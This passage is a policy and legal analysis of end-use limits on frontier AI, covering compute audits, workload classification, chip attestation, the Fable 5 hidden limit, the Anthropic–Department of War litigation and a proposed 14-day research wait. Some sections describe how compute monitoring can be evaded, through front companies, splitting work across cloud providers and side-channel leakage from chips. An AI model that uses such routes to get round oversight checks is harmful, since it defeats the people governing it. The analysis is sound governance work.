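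The test for use before a sale is a business cross-check. A customer declares its line of business and what it will run on the chips, and an accredited auditor compares this with company registers, annual reports and other public records. If a small biology laboratory orders enough chips for a frontier model, the auditor has reason to ask questions. The check is fairly cheap because it uses mostly public information, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low. A front company with a suitable business would pass, as would a real hospital group that also trained a forbidden model.

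The other is an audit of a cloud provider. Twice a year, the provider adds up each customer's computation from its billing and usage records, using the formula above, and reports the totals to BIS or an auditor. Customers could defeat the audit by splitting work among providers, unless the providers shared information, as banks do to detect fraud. Such audits were meant for future limits on cloud customers, since none existed when Avellar and Grunewald wrote. The November rule now imposes such a limit, but on chip speed instead of total computation.

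The table compares these two methods with workload classification and with on-chip metering, in which a chip would count its own operations.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business cross-check | Whether the stated use fits the customer's business | Similar checks exist | Experts' judgement |
| Provider audit | How much computation a customer used | New, but feasible in about a year | Experts' judgement |
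| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model | Usable with cooperative customers | Experiments on one to eight chips |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | Needs more research | Proposed designs |

Avellar and Grunewald considered expense, the burden on companies and the work for BIS, but they did not calculate what either check on use would cost. They also warn that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computation. An audit of the largest customers would miss such uses.

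### Why inference is harder to govern

A large training run is a long job by a customer the provider can identify, whereas inference consists of millions of short requests, often sent automatically by software. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the main legal thresholds count only the computation used in training. A developer can stay below them with a smaller model that does more computation for each answer. Monitoring inference is also more intrusive than monitoring training, since it may mean examining what individual people ask.

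*Beyond Training* covers 20 methods for governing inference, 15 of which rely on technology already in commercial use. But Ansari found none that would be adequate against a state-level operator running the model itself. Ansari based these ratings on published evidence, not on attempts to defeat the methods, and a second person checked seven of the 20.

Help with AI research is especially hard to detect. When an engineer asks a model to repair training code, the model's chips do ordinary inference. Their power use depends on how much text they process and has no obvious connection with its subject, so a request for help with a novel could produce the same readings. The hardware experiments mostly treat training as suspicious and inference as permitted, so this forbidden use would be classed as permitted.

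The computation involved is also tiny. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, and its engineers get 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each from a model of the same size. The training run takes about three million times as much computation as all the answers together, yet one of those answers might help the engineers fix a fault that would have ruined the run.

Automated research on a large scale would be easier to notice, because AI agents that run experiments need many chips and some of those experiments involve training. An inspector could then measure the experiments, but could not tell from the measurements whether a person or a model had thought of them. Request classifiers like those on Claude Fable 5 at least work on the text of the customer's request.

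### A weakness in every chip?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a government-required chip component for examining computations would be at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability" and at worst a tool for surveillance. As a precedent, Ball cites hackers linked to China who broke into US telephone networks partly through systems that the law required for police wiretaps. Ball also expects such controls to push some AI use underground and encourage other countries to build their own chips.

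The danger depends on what the component can do. Some designs in Ansari's hardware survey would stop a chip from working without a valid licence. If attackers took over the licensing system, they might be able to shut down a hospital's computers. A sensor around a power cable can't send commands to the chip, so Ball's objection applies to it much less.

Even a sensor can leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a neural network's design and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text. One precaution is to record less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 samples, but they did not test whether this would stop such attacks.

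Supporters of hardware monitoring also propose attestation, in which a chip uses a secret built-in key to prove its identity or sign its readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need signed readings, protection against tampering at the source and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Parts of such a system exist, but a complete one for verifying workloads remains a proposal. Nvidia is developing a way to check a chip's location that relies on attestation, according to Avellar and Grunewald. A genuine signature would show that the readings were authentic, but not that the customer's purpose was allowed.

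Limited disclosure would address some of the privacy concerns. A provider could report a customer's total computation without handing over the code, or a sealed area of the chip could confirm certain facts about a program while keeping its data secret. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the second option needs further technical work.

Independent auditors could also examine sensitive records and tell the government only whether a company had complied. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit these auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself.

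## Who may impose such limits, and on what conditions

A customer's requests and the readings from a chip don't reliably show what the customer is working towards, so anyone who enforces an end-use restriction will sometimes be wrong. The people affected can reasonably ask who gave a company or an official the authority to decide, and what they can do about a mistake.

### A company's right to refuse

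A company that sells access to a model can argue that it has no duty to help anyone. It knows more than outsiders about what the model can do, and it bears some responsibility if it sells help that it expects to cause harm. AI companies have acted on this view for years. RUSI traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it with selected partners.

The usual objection is that a stated safety reason can hide a commercial motive. Interconnects described the hidden limit on Fable 5 as one of several "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". It also argued that no private company will end up with sole control of a technology this powerful.

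Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can check which motive best fits the limit it sets. A company worried only about careless rivals might exempt a rival with safeguards as good as its own, or sell it access under outside inspection, while a company protecting its lead would restrict every rival. Anthropic announced no exception for careful rivals, which fits the commercial motive better. Anthropic could reply that its worry about hidden flaws in its own model applies to careful rivals too. Anthropic would also be a poor judge of its competitors' safety.

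A company can have both motives at once, so a rule that allowed only purely safety-minded limits would be impossible to apply. It is more practical to look at how a limit works and how easily a refused customer can go elsewhere. A customer refused by one of five comparable suppliers loses some time, but if all five refuse, they have decided that the customer can't do the work, and they owe the customer much fuller reasons and a chance to appeal.

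### Terms that forbid competing models

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and OpenAI and Google have used similar clauses. Anthropic can enforce its clause fairly easily by closing a customer's account. Winning damages in court would be harder, because Anthropic would have to show what the customer built with Claude's help and what that cost Anthropic.

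California, where Anthropic is based, has unusually strict law on contracts that stop people from doing business. But in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court held that judges should assess such restraints between companies by whether they harm competition more than they help it. Anthropic's clause has a reasonable chance of passing that test if a court reads it as a limit on what customers do with Claude, because they can still compete using other tools. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to let a software company enforce its copyright while it used a much broader clause, which banned customers from writing any competing software for 99 years.

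Clauses against distillation are also open to challenge because a company may not own its model's answers. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected the social network X's attempt to enforce its terms against a firm that copied users' public posts, because X was in effect claiming a copyright it didn't have. A distiller could make a similar argument about Claude's answers, though it would be less persuasive if the distiller had also used false identities.

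Competition law gives a refused customer little help against a supplier acting alone. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a business may choose its customers if it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it added that even a monopolist rarely has to help its rivals. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a dominant ski company was held liable for ending a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival for no good business reason. A customer could compare this with Anthropic turning away paying laboratories, but would first have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power. That would be difficult while OpenAI sells models that sometimes score higher. European law generally requires a dominant company to supply a rival only when the rival can't do without the product.

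The law is much stricter if competitors act together. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to help any other company build frontier models. This would solve the problem of customers switching suppliers, but it would also shut out the leading companies' challengers. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

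Ball warns that frontier companies could break antitrust law by sharing information even on safety subjects such as monitoring for misuse, and suggests that they work through a government or private intermediary. Company limits are therefore legally safest when one company acts alone, but they are also easiest to avoid then. An industry-wide limit probably needs government backing.

### The security mandate and the missing rules

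There are good reasons for a government, instead of Anthropic, to decide which uses threaten national security. A government can bind every developer, including the careless ones, it has intelligence reports that companies lack, and voters can remove it. But it can fine or imprison people who disobey, so people need some protection against its mistakes. This protection usually includes published rules, reasons for each decision, notice, and an appeal that ends in court.

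The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the US government has taken the power to restrict access to models without the accompanying protections. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it acknowledges that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the June order against Anthropic made later requests hard to refuse. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited release of GPT-5.6 as "bad news". In early August, the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for frontier models but declined to publish it.

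The think tank opposes the administration on many issues, but it concedes that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It is more worried about secrecy. For example, it says officials could secretly approve the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election.

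The White House replies that companies need no permission, though no developer is known to have tested that claim by refusing a request and releasing its model anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models under government pressure, so "de facto licensing" is still a fair description of their position. In one respect they are worse off than under an ordinary licensing system, which would tell applicants what standard they had to meet and give them a decision they could challenge.

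RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, under which the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models. Those powers are set out publicly in Articles 91 and 92, while the US executive order relies on a classified threshold. RUSI also warns that without a shared standard, each company has to negotiate with the government alone, and a company already in trouble with the government has little power to refuse.

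Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to expand the government's power over models so that officials can block both public releases and internal training, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because researchers don't yet know how to measure the risks well. He still prefers giving the government this power to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

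Ball would instead have the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Competing certifiers might adapt faster than a single regulator, though Ball recognises that they could also compete to be lenient. Amodei rejects giving developers legal protection in return for certification. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and Mowshowitz agrees. Under Ball's proposal, someone harmed by a certified developer's customer might be unable to sue the developer.

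### Is access to a model free speech?

In the 1990s, American courts considered whether export licensing violated free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program. The government required an export licence because foreigners could read anything he put online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, without firm deadlines or court review. The full court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding precedent.

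The law professor Peter Junger brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs for his students. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes computers do things, and the court said the government may regulate this function if it has a substantial interest and doesn't burden speech more than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met this standard.

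These cases would help someone who publishes training code or a paper about it. They are less useful for model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn another programmer's ideas. A customer of Fable 5 sees neither the code nor the weights, so they would have to argue instead that people have a right to receive the model's answers. Many of those answers contain ordinary information, and the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information since the 1960s. The government would reply, following *Junger*, that it is regulating what the model can do, such as finding ways into computer networks.

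A user's location also matters. The First Amendment generally protects foreigners living in the United States, but in 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Canadian developer in Ohio would therefore have a better claim against the June order than a Canadian company in Vancouver. Neither could use the First Amendment against Anthropic's own limit, because the amendment restrains only the government.

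The procedural part of *Bernstein* may be more useful than the part about speech. Even if using a model isn't speech, officials who act without published criteria, deadlines or a clear process for court review are likely to make mistakes and leave them uncorrected.

### Users who have no vote

Foreign users are in a weaker position than American ones because they can't vote out the officials who exclude them. They have no say over Anthropic either, and its limits also apply to them. The best defence is that a government answers to its own citizens, and no country has a right to another's technology. That justifies the United States in putting its own security first, but not in imposing a rule that hurts allies without making Americans safer. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that everyone would need in a crisis.

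Foreign governments and companies can respond by depending less on the United States. According to RUSI, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. If more countries do the same, American officials and companies will have less influence over how people there use AI.

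Foreign users could get some protection without a vote. The United States could publish its criteria for approving foreign organisations and warn allied governments before it cuts off access. An American supplier can also sue when its foreign customers can't. RUSI reports that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it will sue if any government orders it to suspend services in Europe. Anthropic didn't sue over the June order, though one of its American customers did.

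### When the customer is the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic tried to keep two use limits on a customer far more powerful than itself, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the department had used a government version of Claude since March 2025 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms applied, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

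In the autumn of 2025, the department began to insist that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to all but the two uses it had already excluded, for which it thought Claude was not yet safe. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for foreign adversaries that might sabotage American systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the department cannot do without a product that the first would label too risky to use.

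Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. Lin accepted that the department could choose its own AI products and could have stopped using Claude. But the evidence suggested that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and officials had given the company no notice or chance to respond. In August, Lin set aside the designation under the first law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim".

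A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, a broader one from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the 2–1 ruling of 25 September. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk if it may manipulate a product in a way that denies the customer its use, even with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

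Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

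The government has a serious argument about dependence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander can't easily replace a model during an operation. The hidden limit on Fable 5 later made this worry more plausible by showing that a supplier can weaken a model for a chosen use without telling the user.

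But this argument supports choosing a different supplier, which everyone in the case agreed the department could do. It is much weaker support for telling contractors to cut every commercial tie with Anthropic, including those unrelated to the military. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

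The government has since made its demand more general. Chatham House reports that a directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A week later, the Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's models. The government was therefore refusing to let Anthropic limit government use of its models while limiting other people's access to them. These positions are consistent only if the government alone should set such limits, and that makes rules on how it sets them more important.

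### Seven conditions

These disputes suggest seven conditions that a use limit should meet, whoever imposes it. It should have a stated purpose, so that people can judge whether it works. Its scope should be narrow, because mistakes affect people with permitted uses. Users should be able to see when it affects them and appeal to someone other than the person who made the decision. An outside auditor should check it, since companies hold the logs and governments hold the classified evidence. It should treat similar cases alike, including the conduct of whoever imposes it. It should also have an end date, because a frontier model may be ordinary within six months.

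The table applies these conditions to Anthropic's limit on frontier model development, as revised on 11 June, and to the Commerce Department's order of 12 June.

| Condition | Anthropic's limit on Fable 5 | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Yes: avoid speeding up less careful developers, and enforce its terms | Partly: named a risk of diversion, but not the military uses |
| Narrow scope | In intention, but no published error rates | No: every foreign national and every use |
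| Visible application | Yes, after two days of hidden use | Users knew of the ban, but not the criteria behind it |
| Appeal | No obvious route for AI researchers | A licence application with a presumption of denial, or a lawsuit |
| Outside audit | None published | None published |
| Equal treatment | Among customers, but not between them and Anthropic | No: a comparable OpenAI model stayed available |
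| End date | None | None, though Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

Anthropic's limit does better than the order, mainly because Anthropic changed it after researchers complained. The limit also needs to meet a lower standard, since Anthropic's customers could turn to another supplier and faced no criminal penalties.

In an emergency, officials may not have time to meet all seven conditions before acting. If a model could help attackers break into hospitals that night, for example, it would be unreasonable to wait for an auditor. Officials could act first and meet the remaining conditions soon afterwards. The Washington appeals court accepted this sequence when it held that urgency allowed the Department of War to give Anthropic notice and a hearing after excluding the company. An emergency order could expire automatically after 14 days unless officials gave reasons to renew it. Under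 this rule, the June order would have lapsed on 26 June, the day Commerce began to relax it. The Center for American Progress supports a similar compromise, in which Congress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

Companies have a different objection, that openness helps attackers. This objection applies to visible filters but not to audits, because an auditor can examine error rates in confidence and publish only a conclusion. METR already examines some of Anthropic's confidential evidence this way.

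### Fourteen days

Equal treatment is the hardest condition for an AI company to meet, because the company has the most to gain from using its best model for its own research. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a small limit on itself.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic, after training a model that "advances the frontier", will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. This restricts almost the same end use as the Fable 5 limit, but the restricted user is now Anthropic. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer, and to let an agency lengthen it. BNN Bloomberg, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), interprets Anthropic's shorter wait as a sign of commercial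 pressure, though Amodei said Anthropic might extend it.

The delay from a wait depends on how much better the new model is. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one did, then:

days lost per new model = days waited × (1 − 1/r)

A 14-day wait sets Anthropic back about 2.3 days if the new model speeds up research by 20%, because the old model can do most of the work in the meantime. If the new model doubles the speed, the wait sets Anthropic back seven days. The wait therefore slows development most when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is when a slowdown would be most useful. There would also be more waits if new models came more often.

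Lifland reports forecasts from a more detailed model. A 14-day wait that developers kept to throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the longer ones generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research altogether while negotiating with China.

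Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this a substantial sacrifice in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because other research continues in the meantime, but the group thought this estimate was slightly too low. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is also moving over 100 staff to safety work.

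The 14-day wait still falls well short of equal treatment. Interconnects estimated that Fable 5 was publicly released more than two months after its training ended. If that is typical, Anthropic could wait 14 days and still use a new model for its own research at least six weeks before any customer could buy it. Anthropic has also paused some launches for safety reasons, which lengthens its researchers' head start unless they stop using those models too.

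Anthropic will also have to decide for itself which models advance the frontier and which projects count as capabilities research. The second distinction is as unclear inside the company as it is for customers. Anthropic at least knows what its own researchers intend, but nobody can penalise it for interpreting these terms in its own favour. Karpf (2026) made a similar criticism of Amodei's earlier proposals in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank regulators are effective only because the government can punish the banks.

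According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could check the company's records to see whether anyone used a new model for capabilities research during the 14 days. If the result were published, including any exceptions, Anthropic's customers would have better evidence about the limit the company sets on itself than they have about the limit it sets on them.
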